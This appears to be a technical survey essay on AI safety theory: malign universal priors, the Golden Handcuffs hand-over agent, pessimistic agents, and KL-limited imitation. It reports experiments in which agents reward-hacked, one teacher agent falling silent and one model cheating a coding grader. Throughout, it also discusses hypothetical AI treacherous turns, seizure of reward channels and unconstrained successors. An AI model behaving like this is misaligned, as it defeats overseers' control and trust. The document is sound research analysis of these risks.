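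### Would a natural machine be safe?

A dogmatic prior misleads an agent because somebody designed the prior's reference machine to have that effect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that a universal prior could be "malign" even if nobody had tampered with the machine. If he is right, finding a natural machine would not make the prior safe.

Xu illustrates the argument with a predictor that must forecast what a person will type next. One program that could do this simulates our universe and reads off the person's keystrokes. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves, spreads and eventually runs its own simulations of our universe. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so neither program is penalised for its enormous amount of computation.

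The inhabitants of the other universe might work out that some short programs read their output from a particular place in it. By controlling that place, they could control those programs' predictions. They would make the programs predict our data correctly for as long as that gained the programs weight, then predict falsely when an important decision depended on the prediction. For example, a false prediction might persuade us to run a program that served their goals.

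Their weight would depend on program lengths. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent life and a place in it to read output from. The predictor's own data would contain far more information, perhaps a megabyte, including the facts that someone was using a universal prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. An honest program has to specify all this, but the inhabitants' program can omit much of it because they can work it out themselves.

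The simulated civilisations could also concentrate on users whose reference machine happens to make the civilisation's own universe simple. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. Ignoring all other universes and decisions would be worth another 30 to 40 bits. On this argument, different machines would expose their users to different simulated civilisations.

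A single natural machine would remove the advantage of looking for users with odd machines. But it would also be the easiest machine for outsiders to guess we were using, and simple laws of physics would presumably have short programs on it.

Making the machine awkward for dangerous programs might not help much either. Xu imagines a version of Python in which every letter of a command must appear ten times. Python's exec command runs any text as ordinary code. For almost any task, the shortest program in the new language therefore consists of exec, with each letter repeated ten times, followed by the rest in normal Python. Such a program bypasses any safety feature that the new language has and Python lacks. Any universal machine has a similar loophole, since it can simulate every other machine.

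Critics have questioned several steps:

- **A program that turns malicious should be more complex than one that stays honest.** Xu answers that the program contains no instruction to turn malicious. The behaviour follows from the inhabitants' goals, which evolved within the simulation.
- **Civilisations with different goals should cancel each other out.** Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision. Which universe that is depends on the machine.
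- **The inhabitants cannot calculate the prior.** *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can neither use it exactly nor simulate anyone who does. They would have to reason about approximations.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a sceptic now partly accepts the argument. The sceptic used to think that if a sound prior gives weight to our being in a simulation, we should too, and no attack is involved. But a universal prior has no built-in assumption that the predictor is part of the world it is predicting, so the data might just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A benign program therefore needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot or a brain. A program containing a civilisation that simulates only decision-makers doesn't need separate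 bits for much of this information.

Wei Dai, whom the post quotes, adds that such a civilisation might run a trillion simulations of our planet. If each had about the same weight as the real planet, together they would far outweigh it. As we continued to observe normal physics, the civilisation could stop the simulations it had intervened in and start new ones from our actual history, so the evidence would never count decisively against our being in a simulation.

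The sceptic still thinks the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". For it to be malign, the other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they can never visit, and they may have to coordinate with rival civilisations they can't easily model. Our universe must also be computable, and a predictor in our universe must be able to reason about the other one.

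A commenter on the post suggests avoiding the problem by considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. A predictor restricted in this way is computable, and its total error is still bounded by the complexity of the best program that meets both limits. Another commenter objects that a full simulation of our universe would take far too long to qualify. The search might instead settle on a short program that is itself a general-purpose predictor, possibly with goals of its own. A bound on total error would not stop such a program from predicting well for years and then making one harmful error.

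No one has proved which kind of program would have more weight. A difference of just 40 bits in length gives the shorter program about a trillion times the weight of the longer one. If Kolmogorov was right that lengths can differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable machines, the honest program could have far more weight than its rival on one reasonable machine and far less on another.

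## An agent that hands over control in novel situations

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, published in April 2026, relies on the far-fetched hypotheses in its universal prior for safety. These hypotheses make the agent treat anything new as risky, and when the estimated risk is high enough, a trusted mentor takes over. The safety theorem holds on every universal machine, but it requires a penalty that grows exponentially with program length. Changing the machine can therefore multiply the penalty by a million, even when the same change would add only a few mistakes to a predictor's error bound.

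### A loss that never happens

The true environment only gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. Like AIXI, the agent calculates the value of the best available policy under its prior. Value is the discounted average of expected future rewards, so it lies between −L and 1.

At each step the agent does one of three things:

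- Occasionally, and less and less often, it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for a while, so that it can learn how well the mentors do.
- If the best available value is −1 or lower, it hands over to a mentor for safety.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value.

Since true rewards are never negative, a value of −1 is possible only if the agent assigns some probability to receiving −L. That probability can be small when L is large. If L is 999,999 and the agent assigns a probability of 0.000002 to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − 1,000,000 × 0.000002, which is −1. In general, a probability of 2/(L + 1) is enough.

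### Measuring how new a moment is

Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by stopping complexity, an idea that Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain it in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* using the example of a driver who needs to know which exit to take from a long road. The direction "exit number N" takes about log N bits to state. "The first exit after the first bridge" takes a fixed number of bits, however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver reaches the exit before seeing the bridge.

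Here the agent's history replaces the road. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history one bit at a time, without looking ahead, and halts exactly at that moment. Andreev and colleagues show that this quantity, like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, is well defined only up to an additive constant.

Ebtekar and Cohen also use the stopping probability of a moment, which is the chance that a program made of coin tosses halts at that moment. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities along any one history add up to at most 1. A history can therefore contain at most 1,000 moments with a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or higher. This limit is the same on every machine, but the choice of machine determines which moments they are.

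Suppose a program can recognise an event E from the history, such as the agent sending an email to the White House. The program "read until E happens, then halt" stops the first time E happens. It needs K(E) bits to recognise E and a few more for the instruction to halt, so the first occurrence of a simple event has a low stopping complexity. To stop at the nth occurrence, the program also has to contain n, so repeated events gradually become less novel.

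Under this measure, a step can count as fairly novel even if nothing unusual is happening. Step 2^100 does, because "Halt at step 2^100" is a short program. On a machine with the number 982,093 built in, step 982,093 would count as novel too.

### Why a simple new event triggers a hand-over

The proof of the safety theorem builds a family of pessimistic hypotheses. Each one is a program made of three parts, i, p and q:

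- p generates ordinary observations and rewards.
- q reads the history as it unfolds and may halt at some point.
- i runs the other two side by side. It passes on p's output for as long as q keeps reading, and once q halts, it replaces every reward with −L.

Consider all such programs in which p fits the history so far and q halts at the present moment. Until now, each of them has predicted exactly what its p predicted, so the agent's experience gives no reason to prefer p alone. The probability that the agent assigns to losing L from now on is therefore at least

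2^(−length of i) × the stopping probability of the present moment.

Years of good rewards reduce this figure only if they make the moment harder to single out. If i takes 39 bits to specify and the shortest stopping program takes 20, the probability is at least 2^(−59). An L of 2^60 is then enough to bring the value down to −1 and make the agent hand over control.

The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. If an action would complete a simple unprecedented event, its value is −1 or lower. The agent acts on its own only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

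For events, the result is that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent is never the first to cause E. Only a mentor can be. C is a constant that covers i and the other fixed instructions. It doesn't depend on the event, the history or L, but it does depend on the machine.

The protection weakens once the mentors have caused E. The agent can cause the nth occurrence only if n × (log n)² is greater than L divided by 2^(K(E) + C), with a slight adjustment for small n. If L is 1,024 times the minimum, the mentors have to cause E 37 times before the theorem allows the agent to do so. That seems reasonable for an event like sending an invoice, but it is less reassuring for a dangerous procedure that a mentor carries out safely because they know when to stop.

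An event also has to be visible in the history when the agent acts. "This action will probably kill everyone next year" qualifies, because it is already true at that point. But a program that recognises this event has to predict the consequences of actions, which may take many more bits than recognising the disaster itself, and perhaps no program can do it.

### Twenty more bits

If K(E) + C is 60 on the machine U, the required L is 2^60, or about 1.15 × 10^18. If the sum is 80 on another machine, L must be about 1.21 × 10^24, roughly a million times as large. If the sum is 360, L must be about 2 × 10^90 times as large as on U. That is a difference of 300 bits between the two sums, which is the kind of difference Kolmogorov expected between reasonable machines.

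If a program can recognise an event, then for each machine some finite L covers it. Changing the machine can make K(E) and C larger or smaller, and both stay finite. However, the theorem does not guarantee that an L that covers a particular catastrophe on one machine also covers it on another. An L of 10^20 covers E on U but may be far too small on V.

The constant C could be large even on a machine that nobody has tampered with. The program i has to make the machine simulate itself, which usually requires an interpreter. In Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a self-interpreter takes a little more than 200 bits. If i needed one that long, L would have to exceed 10^60 even for the simplest event. The example's figure of 60 bits is therefore optimistic, unless the designers pick a machine with i's task built in.

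The formula gives a value of L that is sufficient but sometimes much larger than necessary. For example, switching to the machine that runs only programs starting with 1,000 zeros multiplies the formula's value of L by 2^1,000. But the switch reduces the weight of every hypothesis by the same factor, so after the first observation the agent has the same beliefs and behaves in the same way as before, and the original L is still sufficient.

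A much smaller change of machine can still make the agent far less cautious. Let V read 20 bits and then run the rest of its input on U. If the 20 bits are all zeros, V leaves U's output alone. Otherwise, it changes every reward of −L to 0. V is universal, and describing any environment on V takes at most 20 more bits than on U. But for each hypothesis that predicts a loss, V contains a version without the loss that fits the past equally well and has about a million times the weight. The probability the agent assigns to a loss from any new event is therefore at most a millionth of what it was on U. An L that was only just large enough on U would have to be about a million times larger on V.

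One altered machine makes programs 1,000 bits longer and the other makes them at most 20 bits longer, but only the second weakens the protection. The agent's behaviour depends on how much weight the frightening hypotheses have compared with the reassuring ones, and a list of program lengths doesn't fully determine this.

### What a large L costs

Designers might respond by making L enormous. The capability results show what they would pay for that. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety hand-overs, over the agent's whole life, is at most

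L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

Here γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment μ. If w is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the program length of μ, the logarithm is 0.693 × K(μ), so the bound grows in proportion to K(μ). But if L is the smallest value that the safety theorem accepts, the bound grows exponentially with the program length of the event to be avoided. The table gives the bound for γ = 0.99.

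| K(E) + C, in bits | K(μ), in bits | Smallest L | Bound on safety hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.05 × 10^6 | 7.3 × 10^10 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 1,020 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 1.21 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^28 |

Adding 20 bits to the description of the event multiplies the bound by about a million, whereas adding them to the description of the environment raises it by only 2 percent. An agent running at a billion steps per second would take about 2.5 million years to make 8 × 10^22 hand-overs.

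This is an upper bound, so the real number could be far smaller. However, the safety theorem implies a minimum, which also grows almost exponentially. The theorem applies even to the trivial event "another step has passed", whose nth occurrence is step n. The agent therefore cannot act at step n, whatever the situation, unless n × (log n)² is large enough.

How long this lasts depends on how much harder the catastrophe is to describe than the passing of a step. If it takes 40 more bits, and L is just large enough to cover it, a mentor must take at least the first 1.2 billion steps. At 60 more bits, that rises to nearly 500 trillion. C cancels out of this calculation because a larger C requires a larger L but also shortens the mentor's period of control for a given L. A machine with i built in would therefore allow a smaller L without shortening that period. To shorten it, designers need a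 machine on which the catastrophe is simpler to describe relative to ordinary events.

The performance guarantee limits the square of the amount by which the agent's value falls short of its best mentor's at each step. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, on every machine, the expected total of these squares over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average goes to zero. But no shortfall is greater than 1, so the total can never exceed T, and a bound above T is uninformative. The bound includes the term 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). With L at 1.15 × 10^18, this term alone exceeds T until T is around 5 × 10^110. Twenty more bits multiply that figure by about 10^36.

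The occasional exploratory episodes take little time by comparison. With γ at 0.99, they account for at most 7 percent of the first trillion steps, and this share does not depend on L or the reference machine.

### How the design differs from a dogmatic prior

Like Golden Handcuffs, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior constrains an agent through the prospect of a loss if it deviates. In both cases, the agent's own actions never produce evidence that the loss wouldn't occur. The dogmatic prior assigns a very high probability, such as 1,023/1,024, to a modest loss, while Golden Handcuffs assigns a probability of perhaps 2^(−59) to a loss of 2^60.

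The builder of a dogmatic prior has to choose a policy to enforce, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen don't name any policy or event. The threat they describe comes from hypotheses that every universal prior already contains, and it is strongest for events that are new and simple.

The mentors also give the Golden Handcuffs agent a way to correct a dogmatic prior's false predictions, which AIXI lacks. When a mentor does something new and no loss follows, the agent rules out the hypotheses that predicted one. The performance guarantee holds for every reference machine, so even a dogmatic one can't keep the agent below its best mentor's level forever. It could still delay the agent from reaching that level for a very long time, and the agent isn't guaranteed to do better than its mentors.

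### The pessimistic agent of 2020

Golden Handcuffs develops an idea from Cohen and Hutter, whose 2020 agent is cautious for a different reason. The 2020 agent considers its models of the world from most to least probable and keeps them until their combined probability reaches β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. With β at 0.95, the agent ignores threats that appear only in the remaining models, which together have a probability of at most 5 percent.

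Rewards in this design lie between 0 and 1, and the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. If every policy's worst-case value is zero, the agent asks its mentor to act. It also asks at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking goes to zero.

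For safety, they consider a copy of the true environment that pays nothing after E happens. If this copy is among the models that the agent keeps, causing E has a worst case of zero, so the agent won't cause it. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w).

As before, w is the prior weight of the true environment. c is the weight of the copy divided by w, which reflects the extra bits needed to describe the event E. The reference machine therefore affects both w and c, because it determines how many bits it takes to describe the environment and the event.

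Cohen and Hutter point out that designers may be able to give the true environment a large prior weight w by letting the mentor act for a long time first and then using the agent's updated beliefs as its new prior. This doesn't help with c, because the true environment and its copy make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then. Suppose training has raised w almost to 1 and describing E takes 60 extra bits. To keep the bound on failure at 1 percent, the designers need 1 − β to be about 9 × 10^(−21). If describing E took 20 more bits, 1 − β would have to be about a million times smaller.

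The newer design removes the environment from the safety condition, since the required L depends on K(E) and C but not on w. Under the theorem's assumptions, safety is certain rather than highly probable. The theorem also covers any event that a program can recognise, while the 2020 theorem covers only those a program can recognise within limits on time and memory. The 2020 agent has the advantage of coming with an algorithm that approximates it, although a very slow one.

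Neither theorem removes the exponential penalty, but they may overstate how much caution is needed in practice. In a plain-language post about the 2020 agent, Cohen describes an agent with two hypotheses about its reward. One is that the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and the other is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward-maximiser might seize the keyboard. A pessimist that takes both hypotheses seriously would not, because seizing it would leave the operators dissatisfied. For this, β only has to be high enough to include the satisfaction hypothesis, and that value could be far below the one the theorem requires. The argument is informal, though, and it depends on the satisfaction hypothesis having a reasonable weight in the agent's prior.

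In the same post, Cohen admits that the agent might not be very useful when it is pessimistic enough for people to be confident it is safe. Cohen and Hutter give a toy example in which the agent outperforms its mentor. The mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better one. They also suspect that people often miss patterns that a 99 percent pessimist would exploit, but 99 percent is very far from the level in the 60-bit example.

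A reader of the post raised a different concern, calling such an agent a sort of conservative "that cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance". In an emergency, the right response may be something nobody has done before. Both agents leave that response to the mentor, who may be too slow.

### Using a learned model in place of the universal prior

The universal prior is uncomputable, so any real version of Golden Handcuffs would have to approximate it. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks how accurate a learned model must be to make the same hand-over decisions as the ideal one. His setting is simpler than Ebtekar and Cohen's because the number of steps is fixed and the hypotheses never stop producing output.

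Let b be a limit on how far the model's probabilities for whole histories can differ from the ideal ones, whichever policy the agent considers. The two sets of decisions are sure to agree when the ideal value is further from the threshold than

(L + 1) × b,

plus any error in planning. An error of one in a billion is harmless when L is 10, since it can shift the value by only about 10^(−8). When L is 1.15 × 10^18, the same error could shift it by about a billion.

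To keep the margin below 1 with that L, b has to be below about 10^(−18). The KL divergence between the ideal predictor and the learned one then has to be below about 2 × 10^(−36) bits over a whole training episode, even if the agent later acts just as it did in training. Since b varies with the square root of the KL divergence, adding 20 bits to the exponent makes the limit on the divergence about a trillion times stricter.

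Suwandi cautions that this doesn't prove that a larger L makes a real agent less safe, because changing L also changes the values and the policies. He suggests raising the threshold by (L + 1) × b, so that the agent never misses a hand-over that the ideal agent would make. But because no value can exceed 1, an agent with a threshold that starts at −1 would hand over at every step once (L + 1) × b reached 2.

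The accuracy requirement is hardest to meet in the rare situations where a hand-over would prevent a disaster. If a situation came up with probability p in training, the model's KL divergence from then on can be 1/p times its divergence for the whole episode. A model can therefore be very accurate on average but badly wrong in those situations.

The environment's program length, K(μ), also matters more when the predictor is approximate. For an exact universal predictor, the total prediction error is bounded by a multiple of K(μ). Suwandi proves that a learned approximation can add an error proportional to 2^(K(μ)), and that such an approximation exists for infinitely many environments. A thousand-bit environment could therefore be a serious problem for an agent with a slightly inaccurate model, though not for the ideal agent.

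A learned model could hand over control exactly when the ideal planner does and still fail where the ideal planner succeeds. In one of Suwandi's examples, there are two equally likely worlds. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 in the first world and nothing in the second, and action 1 does the reverse. The ideal planner calculates the same expected reward for both actions and takes action 0. A learned model with a tiny bias towards action 1 takes that action instead. Neither hands over control, because both calculate an expected reward of about 1/2. In the first world, the ideal planner always succeeds and the learned one always fails. The example doesn't contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which concerns the exact agent, but a practical version would need a separate guarantee for what the agent does between hand-overs.

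### Choosing L without knowing the catastrophe

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limitations. The agent is uncomputable, and it can't tell good novelty from bad. If an outcome requires better performance than any mentor can achieve, and a short program can recognise that outcome, the agent will not achieve it either. The guarantee also assumes that the mentors never cause the catastrophe, even when they take over halfway through somebody else's plan. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

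The choice of machine is not on their list. They fix a universal machine at the start and state their results up to a constant. Apart from a footnote about AIXI's prior, they don't discuss how designers should choose the machine or how large the constant might be. They do say that experiments will have to show whether designers can tune L to a useful compromise between safety and performance.

Tuning L is difficult because the design is meant to prevent catastrophes that nobody has defined. To check that L covers a particular catastrophe, designers need an upper bound on K(E), and the straightforward way to get one is to write a program that recognises the catastrophe. But if they could write that program, they could use it to forbid the catastrophe directly.

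The alternative is to pick the largest practical L and accept whatever the theorem then covers. If L is 2^80 and C is 40, it covers every event with a complexity of up to 40 bits. Sending an email to the White House might fall within that limit on a machine with the concept of an email built in, but exceed it on a bare Turing machine. If it exceeds the limit, the theorem gives no assurance that the agent would leave the email to a mentor.

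## Keeping an agent close to a learned imitation of people

Golden Handcuffs makes an agent give up control when a situation looks new. Developers who fine-tune language models have usually used a different safeguard, which leaves the agent in control but limits how far it may depart from a model trained to imitate people. In a paper for the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues proved that this limit can fail in new situations, even if the imitator is an ideal predictor with a universal prior. The reference machine partly determines how tight the limit has to be.

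### What a KL limit allows

Unlike a complexity budget, a KL limit depends on how probable the agent's actions are under a base policy. Each action contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for that action to the base policy's. The KL divergence is the expected total of these logarithms when the agent acts. Cohen and colleagues take the total over the agent's whole lifetime and assume the worst possible observations.

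If the base policy takes some action one time in 1,000 and the agent always takes it, the agent's KL divergence from the base policy is 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite, so no finite limit allows it. This makes KL divergence a better choice than total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a total variation limit of one percent, an agent could cause a disaster one percent of the time even if the base policy never would.

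However, the base policy in practice is only an imitator of the people the designers trust. Training makes the divergence from the people to the imitator small, but that doesn't make the divergence from the agent to the people small. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, while the imitator and the agent both take it one time in 1,000. The divergence from the people to the imitator is 0.001 nats. The divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite.

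### The price of switching to reward maximisation

In the theorem, trusted people choose the first actions, and a universal mixture ξ learns to predict what they would do next. The agent then tries to maximise a utility function u, such as the sum of its future rewards, while staying close to ξ. It also uses ξ to predict the results of its actions. Cohen and colleagues focus on cases where u is imperfect and a near-maximal score is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get one is to seize control of the reward and keep people from interfering.

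Let h be the history so far, and suppose that an event E has just happened for the first time. Choose any value v below the best that the agent could achieve. Then some policy p has a value above v and satisfies

KL(p || ξ) < 0.693 × [K(u) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d] nats.

The constant d doesn't depend on the event, the utility function, the time or the length of the agent's life. (The 2024 preprint divides the bracket by log 2 instead of multiplying. Its proof supports the tighter bound given here, which is simply the number of bits in the bracket converted to nats.)

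Call the number of bits in the bracket Δ. The proof works as follows:

- Take any model ν of how people behave. Build a second model ν′ that copies ν until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The program for ν′ is at most Δ bits longer than the program for ν.
- Since E has never happened before, ν and ν′ have made exactly the same predictions. The data therefore can't favour ν over ν′, which keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight of ν.
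- This is true for every ν, so at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on models in which people start maximising u now.
- A policy that does this with certainty has a divergence from ξ of at most Δ bits for the rest of its life.

With Δ at 40, the imitator assigns a probability of at least one in a trillion to people suddenly becoming reward-maximisers. Someone who only sampled actions from the imitator might never see this happen. But a limit of 28 nats allows the agent to switch with certainty, and the switch uses the same number of nats whether the agent then acts for ten steps or ten million. Until E happens, the agent can imitate people without using any of the 28 nats.

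The difference between sampling and optimising explains how *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) can argue that imitation alone is probably not an extinction risk. The paper rejects the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument", among others.

The models ν′ in this proof resemble the pessimistic hypotheses that Ebtekar and Cohen use to make an agent cautious, which predict that a terrible loss will follow a new event. But the models ν′ predict that people will maximise reward after a new event, which allows the agent to maximise reward too.

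### Why maximising reward has a short description

A plan for getting the maximum reward may involve thousands of intricate steps, but the program that produces it can be short. It only has to search for actions with a high expected reward, using predictions from the universal mixture. If u just adds up rewards, K(u) is also very small. A program that reproduces the habits and scruples of the people the imitator copies may not be comparably short.

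The term K(v × ξ(h)) is harder to interpret. It appears because the search stops at a target value v, and the proof can only compute that target after multiplying it by the probability ξ assigned to the history. For a long history, this product is a tiny number with no obvious pattern. However, v can be any value below the optimum, so one can choose it to make the product simple.

For example, if the product is a suitable power of two, v is at least half the best achievable value, and seven more bits bring it within one percent of that value. If the exponent is around a billion, writing it in binary takes another 30 bits, or 21 nats, unless it has a pattern that allows a shorter description. So the "one simple policy" may take more bits to describe than it first seems to, even before counting the event and the constant.

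In response to Cohen and colleagues, one reader on the forum LessWrong questioned whether imitation generalises worse than reward. The reader argued that an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. Another replied that reward generalises further, because someone might reward an agent for winning a game of chess or curing malaria even if it took steps no person would take.

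That reply seems right about what people would reward, but the theorem holds even if the imitator extrapolates well. Even if it gave 99.9999 percent of its probability to exactly what people would do, the remainder would be enough for an agent with a loose limit.

### Why more training data barely helps

The theorem holds for any amount of data, so a longer record of human behaviour doesn't by itself make a looser limit safe, even though it makes the imitator more accurate. The main effect of more data on the theorem is that fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the next one takes more bits to describe.

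Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which is always new when it happens and has a short description whenever T does.

The agent doesn't have to wait for the simplest such event, which might be extremely far in the future. The length of the history passes a power of two every time it doubles. After 2^40 steps, about a trillion, the next power of two has the exponent 41, which takes six bits to write. After 2^80 steps, the next exponent is 81, which takes seven. Squaring the amount of data has added one bit, plus any change in the few bits that mark where the number ends.

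These events are new only in a technical sense, but Cohen and colleagues also give the more ordinary example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their developers' enormous datasets.

### What the reference machine changes

On every universal machine, d and the three complexities are finite, so some finite limit permits a near-optimal policy. The size of that limit depends on the machine. Cohen and colleagues don't give a value for d, but they call it small because it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements.

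The KL budgets in the paper's experiment, 10 and 20 nats, are only about 14 and 29 bits. If d alone exceeds 29 bits, the theorem doesn't establish that a near-optimal policy fits within either budget. On a bare machine, d probably does exceed 29 bits, because the search has to run the programs that make up ξ, so it needs an interpreter. If d is around 200 bits, roughly the size of Tromp's interpreters, the theorem doesn't establish that a near-optimal policy fits within any budget below about 139 nats.

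A larger constant weakens the warning here, whereas in Golden Handcuffs it weakens the protection. A weaker warning shouldn't reassure designers, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on how far a dangerous policy must diverge from the imitation. If the bound is 200 nats, a dangerous policy might need only 10.

A large d also matters less for long-lived agents. An agent allowed to diverge by 0.01 nats per token can diverge by a total of 1,000 nats, or about 1,443 bits, over 100,000 tokens. That could cover the bits needed for an interpreter and a fairly complicated event, with plenty to spare.

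The choice of machine affects the imitator as well as the bound. On a machine with a reward-maximising planner built in, d might be only a few bits. The imitator would then assign a noticeable probability to people turning into such planners after any simple new event, and a tight limit would no longer stop the agent from turning into one.

In general, changing the machine from U to V changes a policy's divergence from the imitator by at most c(V,U) + c(U,V) bits, because each machine's mixture contains the other's. If the constants are 150 and 200 bits, as in the earlier example, the divergence could rise or fall by as much as 243 nats. The effect is additive and bounded, but it can be many times larger than the limit on divergence.

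The merging theorem doesn't remove this problem, because it makes the *differences* between two predictors' probabilities shrink, while KL divergence depends on their *ratios*. Suppose one imitator gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. Their predictions are almost identical, but an agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the first imitator and 28 from the second. A 20-nat limit would therefore allow the action only with the first imitator.

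At one point in their proofs, Cohen and colleagues use their freedom to choose the machine. They need separate beliefs about people's actions and about the world's responses, so they switch to a programming language in which each program has one part for the actions and one for the responses. They note that their earlier results still apply because they had never specified the language. The switch is legitimate for a theorem that holds on every machine, but it can change the value of d.

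### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether a real imitator has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A small sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The unmodified Mixtral also served as the base policy.

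They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for divergence on each token. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. They therefore designed the agent with a hard cap on total divergence per episode and raised the cap gradually during training. They trained three agents with a final cap of 20 nats and four with a final cap of 10, but discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

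The agents drifted towards empty replies. If the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and the sentiment model scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget early in the conversation to establish this silence, and needed little more to maintain it. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget for that switch and didn't always manage to keep the conversation empty.

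Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the transcript from the agent with the larger budget, treating the base model's budget as zero. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
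| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Giving the teacher more room to optimise made its behaviour worse and simpler. Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget halved the divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence, since a low average per token can hide a single permanent change of behaviour.

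They also argue that the agents had moved further from real people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. It seems implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If that is right, Mixtral gave this simple behaviour more probability than the human data justified, and training amplified it.

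The experiment supports most of the theory's argument, because the imitator didn't rule out a simple behaviour that people rarely or never show, and an agent trained for reward exploited that. It doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal, since silence is simple whatever the reward and happened to score well with this one. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event.

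The experiment doesn't measure d either. It used Mixtral's probabilities, which come from its training data and architecture, in place of a universal prior. Under those probabilities, silence was likely enough to fit within a 10-nat budget, where the theorem may well be uninformative.

Another LessWrong reader compared the result to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker changes a picture slightly to produce a large change in the output. Here the attacker is the training process, and the KL limit defines what counts as a small change. The reader suggested checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. No one seems to have tested such a check for this problem.

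### Tests since 2025

Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo are now several generations old, and practice has changed. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were agents with a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some newer models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave the penalty out.

More recent experiments suggest that a strong enough KL penalty can stop an agent from exploiting its reward, but often also prevents the improvement that training was supposed to produce. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks with a grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, the model cheated 49.8 percent of the time under the system prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty reduced the rate to zero, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under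 every prompt.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for penalties that compare how often an agent and a known safe policy visit each situation. When the best policy was very different from the safe one, often no penalty strength both prevented cheating and allowed the improvement. This held for both KL divergence and an alternative measure, across ten random seeds.

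These results fit the view that useful and harmful departures from the imitation can incur similar penalties. They don't test the theorem's more specific prediction, that an agent could behave well until a simple new event and then switch. An agent that doesn't cheat on familiar coding tasks could still switch later.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. They borrow a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like an ordinary Bayesian imitator, the new imitator assigns weights to many models of the person it is copying. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.

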